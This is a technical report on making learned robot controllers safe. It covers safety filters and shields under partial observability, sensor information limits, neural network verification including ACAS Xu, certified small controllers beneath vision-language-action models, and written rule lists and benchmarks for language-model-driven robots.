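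Mootz and colleagues compared three ways to build a filter in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. Each run puts a block in a random place, and only the camera can show where it is. All the filters received the same images and the ball's position and speed. The *add-on* design trains a classifier on the latent state of an ordinary world model. *Joint training* also uses the safety labels to train the world model. The *separate encoder* is a second network that learns from the safety labels alone. They calibrated all three filters to accept about 2% of unsafe actions.

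| | Add-on | Joint training | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Unsafe actions accepted, where the block was the danger | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The trained filters refuse far fewer safe actions than the overlap would suggest, because their classifiers can make different decisions within the same cell. The separate encoder still does best on both measures. Without a filter, 48% of runs ended in a collision. With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter, but the ball touched a wall in 6% of runs, compared with 1% or less for the other two.

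The add-on filter's decisions barely depended on the block. Mootz and colleagues tested it on 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same push safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The filter made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, although the block was clearly visible in the image. The world model had learned to predict its own next latent state, and apparently it could do that without tracking the block.

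This filter still met its 2% target because most of the unsafe actions involved walls, but it accepted 15% of the unsafe actions where the block was the danger. A delivery robot could fail in the same way. If most of its recorded near-collisions are with walls and trolleys, a filter that cannot recognise people might pass a calibration test on "collisions" and still let the robot run into people. To protect people, an engineer has to calibrate on them separately, and can use the rule "never strike a person" to pick out the relevant cases.

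The classifier's performance depends on more than the information it receives. When Mootz and colleagues gave the same classifier the exact position of everything, it rejected 26% of safe actions, more than it did with the separate encoder. Presumably the encoder had already arranged the facts in a form that the classifier could use easily. The results come from one maze and one world model, and the size of the overlap depends on how finely the cells are divided. The comparison still distinguishes information that the first encoder dropped, which a second encoder can recover, from information that the images never contained, which only a new sensor can supply.

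### Keeping track of every possibility

A designer who can list the hidden facts in advance can do much better. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, studied *shields*, which are safety filters that remove unsafe actions from the choices of an agent while it learns by trial and error. Like robot C at its guard door, their shield has to keep a set $B$ of all the states that the agent might be in. After action $a$ and observation $z$, the new set is

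$$B' = \{\, s' : \text{action } a \text{ can lead from some } s \in B \text{ to } s', \text{ and } z \text{ is possible in } s' \,\}.$$

The shield permits an action only if, whatever the agent observes next, it will still have some way to stay safe from every state in the new set. The designer needs to know which changes are possible but not how likely they are. For a rule that only forbids things, the model may include changes that never happen, but it must not leave out any that do.

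Carr and colleagues tested the shield in six small grid worlds. Over 5,000 training runs, an agent without a shield broke the rules 3,153 times on average, and it continued to break them after training. With the shield, there were no violations. Giving the agent the set $B$ without the shield was not enough to prevent violations, because the set only describes where the agent may be now. The agent still had to learn by trial and error which actions lead to violations.

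In one of these worlds, the agent has to reach an exit without meeting a faster robot that it can see only from nearby. The agent can scan the whole grid instead of moving. When the shield blocked two of its moves because the other robot might have been close, the agent scanned, which narrowed down where the other robot could be. The delivery robot could likewise stop at a blind corner and turn its camera before going on. A robot can thus make up for a limited sensor if its actions include ways of looking.

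Shields for large worlds take a lot of computation because there are exponentially many such sets. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) divide the world into parts, such as the four quarters of a grid, and compute a smaller shield for each. Each part also includes the states just across its border, so that the agent cannot leave one part safely and enter the next one in danger. They report safe operation in worlds a hundred times larger than earlier methods could handle.

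A shield for the rice bottle would keep both "full" and "empty" in its set of possible states and forbid tilting until the arm had measured the bottle's weight. It could do this only because someone had put both possibilities into the model. Kim and colleagues describe this as the difference between known and unknown unknowns. A hand-written model can represent uncertainty about a quantity it names, but a latent state learned from colour images may not represent temperature.

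### Limits that no controller can beat

In *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022) calculate a limit on how well any controller can perform with a given sensor, which a larger network or more training cannot raise. They would like to settle disputes such as whether self-driving cars can manage with cameras alone.

For a single decision that either succeeds or fails, their bound depends on two numbers. One is $q$, the best success rate the robot could achieve with its sensors switched off. The other is $I$, the mutual information between the sensor's reading and the true state of the world. No controller can have a success rate $p$ above the largest value that satisfies

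$$p\log_2\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q} \;\le\; I.$$

The left-hand side measures how far $p$ is from $q$, so a robot's information limits how much the robot can improve on blind guessing.

The robot that cannot stop in time has to swerve past a person who is equally likely to be standing by either wall. If it cannot see the person, it succeeds half the time.

| Information from the sensor (bits) | Highest possible success rate |
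|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 89% |
| 1 | 100% |

If the detector supplies half a bit, the robot will hit the person at least 11% of the time, however good its program is.

Majumdar and colleagues applied the bound to a simulated robot that must choose one of ten manoeuvres to get past six randomly placed pillars. With a sensor that measures distance along 5 rays, every possible controller avoids collisions in at most 79% of runs. With 50 rays, an ordinary neural network avoided them in about 86%. A buyer can therefore conclude that the 5-ray sensor is inadequate without waiting for a better program.

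How much sensing a robot needs also depends on the task. In another of their examples, a robot starts somewhere in a short row of squares and must reach a goal without falling into lava. Moving left, then right, then right again takes it to the goal from every starting square, so it needs no sensor.

The bound requires an accurate description of the sensor's noise, and Majumdar and colleagues leave the case of a wrong description to later work. The bound can also overstate how good a sensor is, because $I$ counts everything the sensor reveals about the state, including facts that do not help with the decision. Finally, the bound applies to a robot that has to choose from a fixed list of actions. The robot among the pillars had to set off, but if its list had included standing still, it could have avoided every collision without a sensor.

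## Verifying a learned controller

Even if the delivery robot's sensors supply enough information for it to follow the rule, an engineer who uses a neural network as the controller still has to show that the network gives a safe command for every reading those sensors can deliver. Nobody can show this by reading the network's parameters, so researchers have written programs that automatically prove statements about networks.

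### Proving a property of a network

*Network verification* means proving that whenever the input satisfies a condition $P$, the output stays out of a forbidden set. In practice a verification program, or *solver*, searches for a counterexample. If $N$ is the network and $Q(y)$ means that the output $y$ is forbidden, the solver has to settle whether

$$\exists x:\; P(x)\land Q(N(x)).$$

If it finds such an input, the engineer can feed it to the network and watch the failure. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for every input that satisfies $P$.

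Here is a toy controller for the cheaper robot. It takes the distance $x$ in metres to the nearest person, from 0 to 3, and outputs a speed $v$ in metres per second:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x-1),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x-2),\qquad v=0.6\,h_1-0.6\,h_2.$$

The two neurons, $h_1$ and $h_2$, each calculate a sum and replace it with zero if it is negative, an operation called a *ReLU*. The robot stands still when a person is within 1 metre, speeds up between 1 and 2 metres, and drives at 0.6 metres per second beyond 2 metres. The property to prove is that $v$ never exceeds 0.7, the speed cap calculated earlier for this robot.

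The simplest method passes *interval bounds* through the network. As $x$ runs from 0 to 3, $h_1$ lies between 0 and 2 and $h_2$ lies between 0 and 1. The output is therefore at most $0.6 \times 2 - 0.6 \times 0 = 1.2$, which is too high to prove the property. The bound is loose because it combines $h_1 = 2$, which occurs only when the person is 3 metres away, with $h_2 = 0$, which occurs only when the person is at most 2 metres away.

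*Linear bounds* avoid some of this waste by keeping $x$ in the formulas. Over this range $h_1$ is never above $\tfrac{2}{3}x$, and $h_2$ is never below $\tfrac{2}{3}(x-2)$. Substituting these gives

$$v \;\le\; 0.4\,x - 0.4\,(x-2) \;=\; 0.8.$$

For the lower bound on $h_2$, any slope from 0 to 1 would have been valid, and solvers adjust such slopes to get the tightest result. Here no slope does better than 0.8, so the property is still unproved.

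Splitting into two cases proves that the speed $v$ stays below 0.7. If $x$ is at most 2, then $h_2$ is zero and $h_1$ is at most 1, so $v$ is at most 0.6. If $x$ is 2 or more, neither sum is negative, so $v = 0.6(x-1) - 0.6(x-2) = 0.6$. Given enough time, a *complete* solver keeps splitting in this way until it finds a proof or a counterexample.

### What solvers could handle in 2026

Each neuron whose sum might be positive or negative doubles the number of possible cases, so a network of 300 neurons has up to $2^{300}$ cases (about $2 \times 10^{90}$). *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) describes this growth as the main limit on earlier solvers. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues reduced the growth by splitting a neuron into its two cases only when the solver needed to, which let them verify networks about ten times larger than before.

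The best current solvers compute linear bounds and stop if these prove the property. Otherwise, they split the problem, either on one neuron or by dividing the range of inputs, and repeat the process on each part. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, 1,982 with proofs and the rest with counterexamples. A deliberately simple entrant that computes linear bounds but never splits the problem gave proofs for 544.

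Solvers in the competition attempted networks with about a hundred to 138 million parameters, though they did not necessarily solve every size. For the largest network, an image classifier, some conditions allowed a change to a single pixel and others allowed changes to every pixel. The range of inputs that $P$ covers matters as much as the size of the network. For an aircraft controller with five inputs, $P$ can cover a large share of the situations it might meet, whereas for a network that takes images, $P$ usually covers one photograph and very small changes to it. One benchmark concerns an indoor robot whose camera moves slightly while it identifies an object. The networks have between 0.5 and 7.4 million parameters, and the movements are about a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance the cheaper robot covers in 14 millionths of a second.

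Some questions of this kind are still too hard for solvers. One entrant tried α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers he had trained to be provably robust, allowing each pixel to change by between 1 and 8 brightness levels out of 255. With 1,000 seconds per question, the solver left 5% of 60,000 questions unanswered, including 14% of those about the worst network.

Solvers can also have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted one wrong answer or missing counterexample from the winner in the main track and 94 from the solver in fourth place. The runner-up had none, although an AI coding assistant wrote it for its developers in two months. Many solvers also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while the computer on the robot rounds every result. The organisers eventually want to require solvers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

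### A verified network that hits people

The toy controller provably never commands more than 0.7 metres per second. In one scenario, a person walks towards the robot at 1.4 metres per second. The robot drives at 0.6 metres per second until she is 2 metres away, takes a quarter of a second to react, and then brakes at its maximum of 0.5 metres per second squared. It is still moving at 0.18 metres per second when they meet, about 1.1 seconds after she came within 2 metres.

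The proof is correct, but the property was too weak. A better one would be "command full braking whenever a person is within 3 metres", which this network fails. The right distance depends on the brakes, the delay and how fast people walk, so a solver that examines only the network cannot check whether 3 metres is correct.

To prove the world-level rule, the engineer has to verify the closed loop. The usual method, *reachability analysis*, starts with a set of possible states, computes every command the network might give in those states, moves all the states forward by one time step, and repeats. Suppose the person stands still somewhere between 2 and 3 metres away, and the robot reaches each commanded speed instantly and holds it for half a second. The table compares the distances that interval bounds predict with the distances that can occur.

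| Time (s) | Predicted by intervals (m) | Really possible (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 to 3.00 | 2.00 to 3.00 |
| 1 | 1.40 to 2.49 | 1.49 to 2.40 |
| 2 | 0.80 to 2.34 | 1.24 to 1.80 |
| 3 | 0.20 to 2.34 | 1.12 to 1.39 |
| 3.5 | −0.10 to 2.34 | 1.08 to 1.27 |

The interval method predicts a possible collision after 3.5 seconds, although this robot never comes within 1 metre of a person. At each step, the method combines the shortest possible distance to the person with the speed the network would command at the longest possible distance, and the error carries over into the next step. Closed-loop proofs therefore need much tighter bounds than a proof about one pass through the network. Tools such as CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, replace the intervals with shapes that keep more of the relationship between the robot's position and its command.

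Another method needs only one step. The engineer combines the controller, the equations of motion and a learned barrier function into one large network, then uses an ordinary solver to check the barrier condition for every state. If the condition holds everywhere, the robot stays safe forever. The competition included such control tasks with two to six state variables and networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. These are small, but a wheeled robot in a corridor may not need many more variables.

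### ACAS Xu

The best-known test of network verification is ACAS Xu, a system that advises an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its designers first computed a very large table of advice. To save memory, they then trained 45 neural networks that reproduce the table in about a thousandth of the space. Each network has six layers of 50 neurons. The system chooses a network based on the previous advice and how soon the aircraft will be at the same height. The chosen network takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and selects one of five pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed.

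Katz and colleagues tested their solver on an early prototype of these networks, and other researchers have used the same networks since. They check ten properties, one of which requires the network to command a turn if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The early proofs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of network and property.

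All ten properties are controller specifications, since they describe what the network outputs for given inputs. The world-level rule is that the aircraft do not come dangerously close. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tested that rule on the closed loop, counting a violation when the aircraft were at the same height and less than 500 feet apart. They made every other assumption as favourable as possible, with perfect sensors, aircraft that followed the advice instantly, and another aircraft that flew straight at constant speed.

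They worked backwards from the collisions:

1. Round the positions, speeds and headings before the network receives them. The network then has a finite number of possible inputs, and a computer can simply run it on each one.
2. Divide all possible collisions into small boxes, 1,267,200 of them in the first attempt.
3. For each box, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, and keep only the states in which the network would have given the advice that leads into the box. Repeat.
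4. If this reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart, there is a route from a normal start to a collision. Replay it with the original network, without rounding. If the original network avoids the collision, use finer rounding and try again.

The search usually found a collision with the original networks in less than a minute. In one case, a slow aircraft received advice to turn as soon as the other came into range, but the turn was too late. The property about approaching aircraft requires only that the network command a turn, so a network can satisfy it and still fail in this way. In another case, a slower aircraft was already moving out of the path of a faster one coming up from behind, and the network turned it back into the path, causing a collision that would not otherwise have happened. In a third, the advice switched from a weak left turn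 to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the other aircraft passed from −180 to 180 degrees. These angles are almost the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the scale the network uses.

Random testing rarely finds such cases. Bak and Tran simulated batches of 1.5 million encounters and found on average 17 collisions per batch with both aircraft at the same height, or one in 88,000. When the aircraft started at different heights, there was about one in 21 million. Earlier simulations with realistic sensor errors had also produced some near-collisions, but could not show whether the sensors or the advice caused them. With perfect sensors, the advice is the only remaining suspect. (All of this concerns the early prototype networks. Bak and Tran did not test the original table or later versions.)

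Bak and Tran proved the system safe for part of its range. When the aircraft that receives the advice flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, no rounded state leads to a collision. Checking this took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. At 964 feet per second, the original network leads to a collision in at least one case. The proof has two gaps. First, it applies only to the system with rounded inputs, though the designers could close this gap by having the aircraft round its inputs in the same way. Second, it checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft flying head-on at 1,200 feet per second each could cross the whole danger zone between checks, since crossing it would take them 0.42 seconds. Bak and Tran mention that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

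### A small network between the large model and the wheels

Many newer robots run on a *vision-language-action model*, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Even a small one has hundreds of millions of parameters, and nobody can verify it over the range of images that a robot sees in a day. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) proposes a design, FEARL, that does not require verifying the large model. The large model converts the images and the instruction into a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1. A second network, with only two layers of 32 neurons, chooses the action based on these numbers and direct readings from simple safety sensors.

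The engineer verifies only the small network. If $s$ is the sensor reading and $z$ is the list of numbers from the large model, each safety property has the form

$$s \in \mathcal{R} \;\Rightarrow\; N(s,z) \notin \mathcal{Y} \qquad \text{for every possible } z,$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is a range of readings and $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of actions forbidden there. Because the property has to hold for every $z$, it makes no difference whether the large model has misunderstood the instruction or mistaken a person for a coat stand.

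Corsi and colleagues tried this on a simulated disc in a square arena, a wheeled indoor robot called Stretch 2 and a four-legged outdoor robot. The indoor robot's safety sensor is a laser scanner that measures distance along 11 rays across the half circle in front of it. Its five properties forbid driving forward or turning towards an obstacle within 0.2 metres. The disc and the outdoor robot use their own position as the sensor reading, and their properties forbid driving further outwards when they are near the edge of the permitted area.

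After training, the small network did not satisfy its properties for every input, so the verifier mapped the *certified* region of inputs where it does. When the robot is outside this region, a shield checks each action and replaces any that are forbidden. The indoor tests compared a custom-built large model with SmolVLA, an off-the-shelf vision-language-action model.

| | Disc | Indoor, custom model | Indoor, SmolVLA | Outdoor |
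|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified share of inputs | 99.4% | 78.9% | 91.2% | 82.7% |
| Violations without shield | 0.0% | 1.3% | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| Violations with shield | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Success without shield | 100.0% | 73.1% | 80.1% | 89.6% |
| Success with shield | 100.0% | 71.3% | 68.2% | 87.2% |
| Actions replaced | 0.09% | 0.12% | 1.13% | 0.74% |

The shield prevented every violation, but with SmolVLA it lowered the success rate by nearly 12 percentage points. The shield replaced only 1.13% of actions, but a run can last 500 steps, which allows for five or six replacements. The small network may also keep outputting the same forbidden turn after the shield has steered the robot away, so that the robot runs out of time.

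With three possible actions and five properties, a computer could easily check every action as it comes, without a certificate. The certificate shows in advance where the shield might have to intervene. It did not predict well how often the shield would intervene here. SmolVLA had a larger certified region than the custom model, yet the shield replaced nine times as many of its actions. Corsi and colleagues note that the number of interventions also depends on how often the robot enters the uncertified region.

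Training the network to rely less on its shield may be difficult. In *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), Fulton, Hunt and colleagues penalised a learning program in a video game whenever it proposed an action that a safety check rejected. Its scores fell, and it did not learn to avoid unsafe situations. Corsi and colleagues suggest training on the counterexamples the verifier finds, which gives the network more specific information about its mistakes.

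In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer leave the learned controller unverified. Instead, a proven formula, similar to the braking condition for the corridor, determines which actions the controller may choose. The guarantee then covers any network, however large, but only while the equations of motion behind the formula are accurate, so a runtime monitor has to check them.

### What the certificate covers

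FEARL's certificate is probabilistic. The verifier tests each box of inputs at 3,500 random points and divides the box further if necessary. With the settings used for the simulated robots, there is at least a 99.99% probability that the network breaks a property in no more than 0.5% of the certified region. A complete solver could determine definitively whether a property holds everywhere for a network this small, but it would only show that the property doesn't. Mapping all the regions where it holds takes more work, and using random points makes this faster.

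The remaining 0.5% has no protection, because the shield does not act inside the certified region. It is also a share of the possible inputs, not of the robot's time. Corsi and colleagues prove that the rate of violations is at most

$$\rho \times \bar d \times \mu,$$

where $\rho$ is the permitted 0.5%, $\mu$ is the size of the certified region, and $\bar d$ measures how strongly the robot's situations cluster. If they were spread evenly over all possible inputs, $\bar d$ would be 1, and the bound for the indoor robot with the custom model would be 0.4%. If the robot spends its time in some small part of the inputs, so that they are 100 times denser there, the bound is 39%, which is no use to anybody. Real laser scans probably cluster at least that much, since most combinations of 11 random distances look like no room at all. The zero violations in the table are therefore better evidence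 for this robot than the bound is.

Corsi and colleagues also ran a version of the indoor controller on a real Stretch 2. They used only 100 random points for this version, which lowered the confidence from 99.99% to 97.6%, and certified 77.1% of the inputs. In 18 runs with the shield, the robot reached its goal 11 times (61.1%) and never collided. Without the shield it reached the goal equally often, but 27.8% of runs ended in a collision, which corresponds to 5 out of 18. The shield therefore seems to have prevented collisions without helping the robot reach its goal more often. Eighteen runs are too few for a strong conclusion, because a robot that collided in 15% of its runs would still get through 18 without a collision about one time in twenty.

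These runs also depended on the assumption that a scanner ray with no valid measurement points into open space, for which the software records 3 metres. Glass often gives no return, so the robot could drive into a glass door while satisfying all five properties. The software also averages the last three to five scans, at about ten scans per second. If a ray has been showing 3 metres and somebody steps in front of it 0.15 metres away, the average does not drop below 0.2 metres until every scan in it shows them, 0.3 to 0.5 seconds later. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 0.4 to 0.7 metres in that time. The properties suit walls and furniture, but for people an engineer would need a threshold calculated from walking speed, as in the corridor.

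### Adding a reverse action

The indoor robot can turn left, turn right or drive forward. Because it cannot reverse, rays that cover only the front are enough for its rules. If a designer added a reverse action, the world-level rule, "the robot hits nothing", would stay the same, but the five properties would no longer imply it, because none of them restricts reversing.

The obvious sixth property would forbid reversing when an obstacle is close behind. The designer cannot write it, because the small network receives no measurement from behind. Its 11 distances are the same whether a person is standing there or the floor is empty, but the rule allows reversing only if the floor is empty. In supervisory control terms, the rule was observable for the old robot and is not observable for the new one. Forbidding all reversing would restore safety but make the new action pointless.

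The remedy is to measure the other half circle. At the same spacing this takes nine more rays, and the property becomes

$$s_{\text{rear}} \le 0.2 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{not } \textit{reverse}.$$

This requires no new hardware on the real robot, since its scanner already covers the full circle and the software discards the rear half. But the small network now has nine more inputs and one more output, so the designer has to retrain it, and the old certificate no longer applies.

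A reverse action would also solve a problem with the present rules. If there are obstacles within 0.2 metres on both the far left and the far right, one property forbids turning left or driving forward, and another forbids turning right or driving forward. Together they rule out all three of the robot's actions, so no network can comply and the shield has no safe action to substitute. With a reverse action, the robot could back out of the gap. It would still need a stop action in case somebody had come up behind it.

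The outdoor robot can already reverse, and five of its ten properties restrict reversing. It senses its own position and heading, which are as informative about the edge of the field behind it as about the edge ahead. But they contain no information about people, so the ten properties would not protect someone standing in the middle of the field.

### Proofs that include a camera

A laser scanner measures distance directly, while a camera supplies pixels. Fulton and colleagues point out that formal models of ground robots typically assume that the positions of all relevant obstacles are known, at least within some error bound. Their system locates objects in the video game *Road Runner* by comparing the screen with stored pictures. It then applies proved safety conditions to those positions, but the proof does not cover the comparison.

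The simplest way to include a camera in reachability analysis is to let the reported distance differ from the true one by up to a fixed amount at every step. If the toy controller's detector can be wrong by 0.2 metres, the robot may come as close as 0.8 metres to the stationary person, instead of 1 metre. The proof covers every pattern of errors up to that fixed amount, but it assumes the amount is correct and does not cover a detector that misses the person completely.

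An error bound is rarely true in all conditions. Sayan Mitra and colleagues have developed *perception contracts*, in which the engineer states how far the output of perception may differ from the truth and under what conditions. For the corridor, a contract might be "when the lights are on and a person is within 3 metres with nothing in between, the reported distance is within 0.2 metres of the true one". The engineer then needs a proof that the closed loop is safe with any detector that meets the contract, and evidence that the actual detector meets it. Under this contract, a person the cheaper robot reports at 3 metres may be at 2.8, which lowers its speed cap from 0.70 to 0.66 metres per second.

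An engineer can also start from the proof and work out how accurate the detector must be. At half a metre per second, the cheaper robot needs 2.13 metres to stop before reaching a person walking towards it. A detector that overestimates distances by up to 0.87 metres would therefore be good enough, and the engineer might prefer a slower robot to a better camera.

The contract itself remains unproved because nobody has a mathematical description of every way a person in a corridor can appear in an image, so the evidence usually comes from tests. If a detector meets the contract on 3,000 independent images, the engineer can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 images of the same kind. At ten images per second, that still allows a failure every 100 seconds, and the test gives no assurance about other kinds of image.

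Barrier functions can allow for measurement error in a similar way. The safety filter has to find one action that satisfies the barrier condition in every state that fits the measurement. If $\hat s$ is the measured state and $e$ is the largest possible error, the condition is

$$B\bigl(f(s,a)\bigr) \ge \alpha\,B(s) \qquad \text{for every } s \text{ with } \lVert s-\hat s\rVert \le e.$$

The earlier cart measures 0.8 metres to the wall, moves towards it at 1 metre per second and can brake at up to 1 metre per second squared. With $\alpha$ at 0.9 and an exact measurement, the filter brakes at 0.69 metres per second squared. If the measurement may be wrong by up to 0.1 metres, it brakes at 0.79, and at 0.3 metres it has to brake fully. With any larger error, the cart may already be outside the safe set, and the filter no longer guarantees safety. This method compensates for poor sensors by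 braking harder, but the engineer still has to supply the error bound $e$, and the proof does not show that it is large enough.

The remaining approach includes the images in the proof. Engineers train a *generative model*, a network that produces an artificial camera image for a given position, and connect its output to the controller's input. The combined network takes a position and outputs a command, so a solver can examine it without a separate statement about images. In an example from Ladner and colleagues, a controller keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the line, its heading, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The solver has to show that the command always stays close to a linear formula, which engineers can then use in place of the network when analysing the closed loop.

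Another of their examples comes close to checking a perception contract. A generator network draws the view from a car with another vehicle at a chosen distance ahead, and a second network estimates that distance from the picture. Four numbers describe the surroundings, and the solver has to show that the estimate stays near the chosen distance over a range of their values.

Such a proof covers every image that the generator can produce for those inputs, which is far more than anyone could test. It does not show that the generator can produce every image the real camera might record. Two numbers are unlikely to capture rain, low sun and fresh tyre marks on a taxiway. If a generator for the corridor learned from pictures of people walking, its images may never include a wheelchair user, and the proof would then not apply when one comes out of the lift.

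## Giving written rules to general-purpose robots

A solver can check a property about distances or angles, but a general-purpose robot that takes orders such as "tidy the kitchen" can cause harm that nobody has defined numerically. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) say that a robot should not, for example, put a soft toy on a hot stove, serve peanuts to somebody with a nut allergy or point a knife at a person. They call this *semantic* safety, and it depends on what things are and what people use them for. FEARL's proofs, which hold however its large model interprets the scene, cannot cover rules of this kind.

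Until recently, most robot software could not interpret rules written in English. Sermanet and colleagues recall that roboticists who were asked in 2009 about building Asimov's laws into robots objected that the laws "are in English". Large language models accept English, so a designer can now put a list of rules before every order the model receives.

Sermanet and colleagues argue that written rules are useful even though a language model may already know that toys burn. Different models know different things, they say, and a small model chosen for its speed may know too little about safety. People can also read, debate and edit a written list. A factory might add a rule that robots freeze when anyone comes near, which would be useless in a hospital, where robots have to work among patients.

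The model still has to interpret each rule for the scene in front of it. Grasping a chainsaw to cut the leg off a table is reasonable for a robot demolishing a wooden structure, but not for a robot butler clearing the dinner table. Whether the request "place finger under this" is harmless depends on what "this" is in the picture.

### AutoRT's rule list

Google DeepMind tried written rules on a large scale in *AutoRT*, a 2024 system that sent 53 one-armed robots around four office buildings over seven months to collect training data. The robots proposed their own tasks, so the designers gave the system's language model three groups of rules to exclude bad tasks.

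| Group | What the rules require | Would a different robot need different rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational | Do not injure a human being. Protect yourself, unless that conflicts with the first rule. Obey people, unless that conflicts with either. | No |
| Safety | Attempt no task involving people, animals or other living things. Do not touch sharp or electrical objects. | Possibly |
| Embodiment | Lift nothing heavier than a book. Attempt nothing that needs two arms. | Yes |

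The foundational rules are Asimov's laws without the inaction clause and with the last two swapped. The designers swapped them because they thought people's requests were more likely to endanger these robots than the reverse.

*AutoRT* describes the safety rules as reflecting what the robots could currently do, although they look like world-level rules. A designer whose robot had a steadier grip might drop the ban on knives. The embodiment rules describe the actions the robot can perform, and they are in the prompt because the language model has no other source of information about the robot's strength. The designer would have to rewrite them for a two-armed robot but could leave "do not injure a human being" unchanged. In this report's terms, the list of rules combines a world-level rule with parts of a controller specification.

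The system used the list in two calls to a language model. The first proposed tasks for the objects in view, and the second checked each proposal against the same rules. The second call either rejected the task and cited a rule, or chose a method for it, such as a scripted grasp or a human operator working by remote control. Its prompt included worked examples, in which putting a new jug on the water cooler breaks the rule about weight and peeling a banana breaks the rule about tasks that need two arms.

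In a sample of 259 proposed tasks, people judged 31 unsafe or impossible. The check rejected 17 of these, along with 28 of the 228 acceptable tasks. The human operators turned down the 14 unsafe or impossible tasks that it missed. In scenes that the designers had deliberately filled with sharp objects, lifelike toy animals and people, 18% of proposals were acceptable without the rules, compared with 83% when both calls included them.

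These are large gains for a page of text, and the language models of 2024 were much weaker than today's. But *AutoRT* acknowledges that putting rules in a prompt does not guarantee that a model will follow them. The robots therefore also paused when the force on a joint passed a threshold, a safeguard that works even if the language model misinterprets every rule. A person also had to keep the robots in sight and could press a stop button.

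### From 84% agreement to payload limits

Sermanet and colleagues built the first ASIMOV benchmark to measure how well models judge such situations. Some of its questions come from reports of injuries treated at about 100 American hospitals, and others from photographs of homes and offices that an image generator altered to make the scenes more dangerous. The model decides whether an instruction is undesirable, and its score is the share of its answers that match people's votes.

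Sermanet and colleagues also had language models write the rules. One model invented a dangerous scene and drafted a rule to prevent the harm. A further process looked for situations in which a rule gave the wrong result and amended it, which raised the score of one list from 68.7% to 80.6%. The best score with any list was 84.3%, higher than with human-written rules or none. The model and the people still disagreed on roughly one judgement in six. They say their lists are for research, not for uses that require safety guarantees.

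Amending a rule can also change what it depends on. Asimov's First Law, taken literally, would stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the process changed the law to require the robot to minimise harm. To apply the amended rule, the robot has to compare the harm from every action available to it. Whether an action is allowed then depends on what else the robot can do, just as having a horn affected whether the robot on the ramp strictly harmed the man.

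The second version of the benchmark, which *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced, tests limits of the robot's body directly. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) shows one of the tasks. The model receives a picture and these instructions:

- Each arm can carry 10 kilograms.
- Any object between 10 and 20 kilograms needs both arms.
- The robot cannot lift anything over 20 kilograms.

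The model then has to point to the objects that meet the constraints. According to *ARC* (2026), which reports the results second-hand, no model in these tests reasoned adequately about the limits of a particular robot's body. The tests date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

Part of the difficulty is that a camera cannot measure weight. A closed suitcase might weigh 4 kilograms or 24, and even a model that understands the payload limit cannot tell which from a picture. The rice bottle poses the same problem. The sensible response is to test the weight or ask someone, but a task that only allows pointing gives no credit for either.

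Google DeepMind's next benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, does test this. Parada (2026) announced it on 30 July 2026 in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, together with a safety report on the new models. The benchmark measures whether a model that directs a robot refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when uncertain. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describe the model that directs the robot, which plans the steps of a task and hands the movements to a vision-language-action model. They report that it follows safety instructions and detects nearby people better than its predecessor and competing models. They also report that it stopped a humanoid when somebody came near and resumed only when the area was clear.

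Timing is a separate problem. On a test of pinpointing moments in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, the model was off by 0.96 seconds on average. A braking proof needs the longest delay, but even using this average as the reaction time, instead of 0.2 seconds, would raise the distance that the old delivery robot needs in the corridor from 3.04 metres to 7.7. A language model may be good at judging whether a robot should carry a knife through a crowd, but faster and simpler equipment should trigger the brakes.

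Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, including healthcare and transport. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* names the functional-safety standards that such systems would eventually have to meet. At performance level d, a common level for industrial robots, a safety function must have less than a one-in-a-million chance of failing dangerously in any hour. A score on a set of test questions does not translate into a failure probability. *ARC* adds that ASIMOV-Agentic tests a model and does not determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

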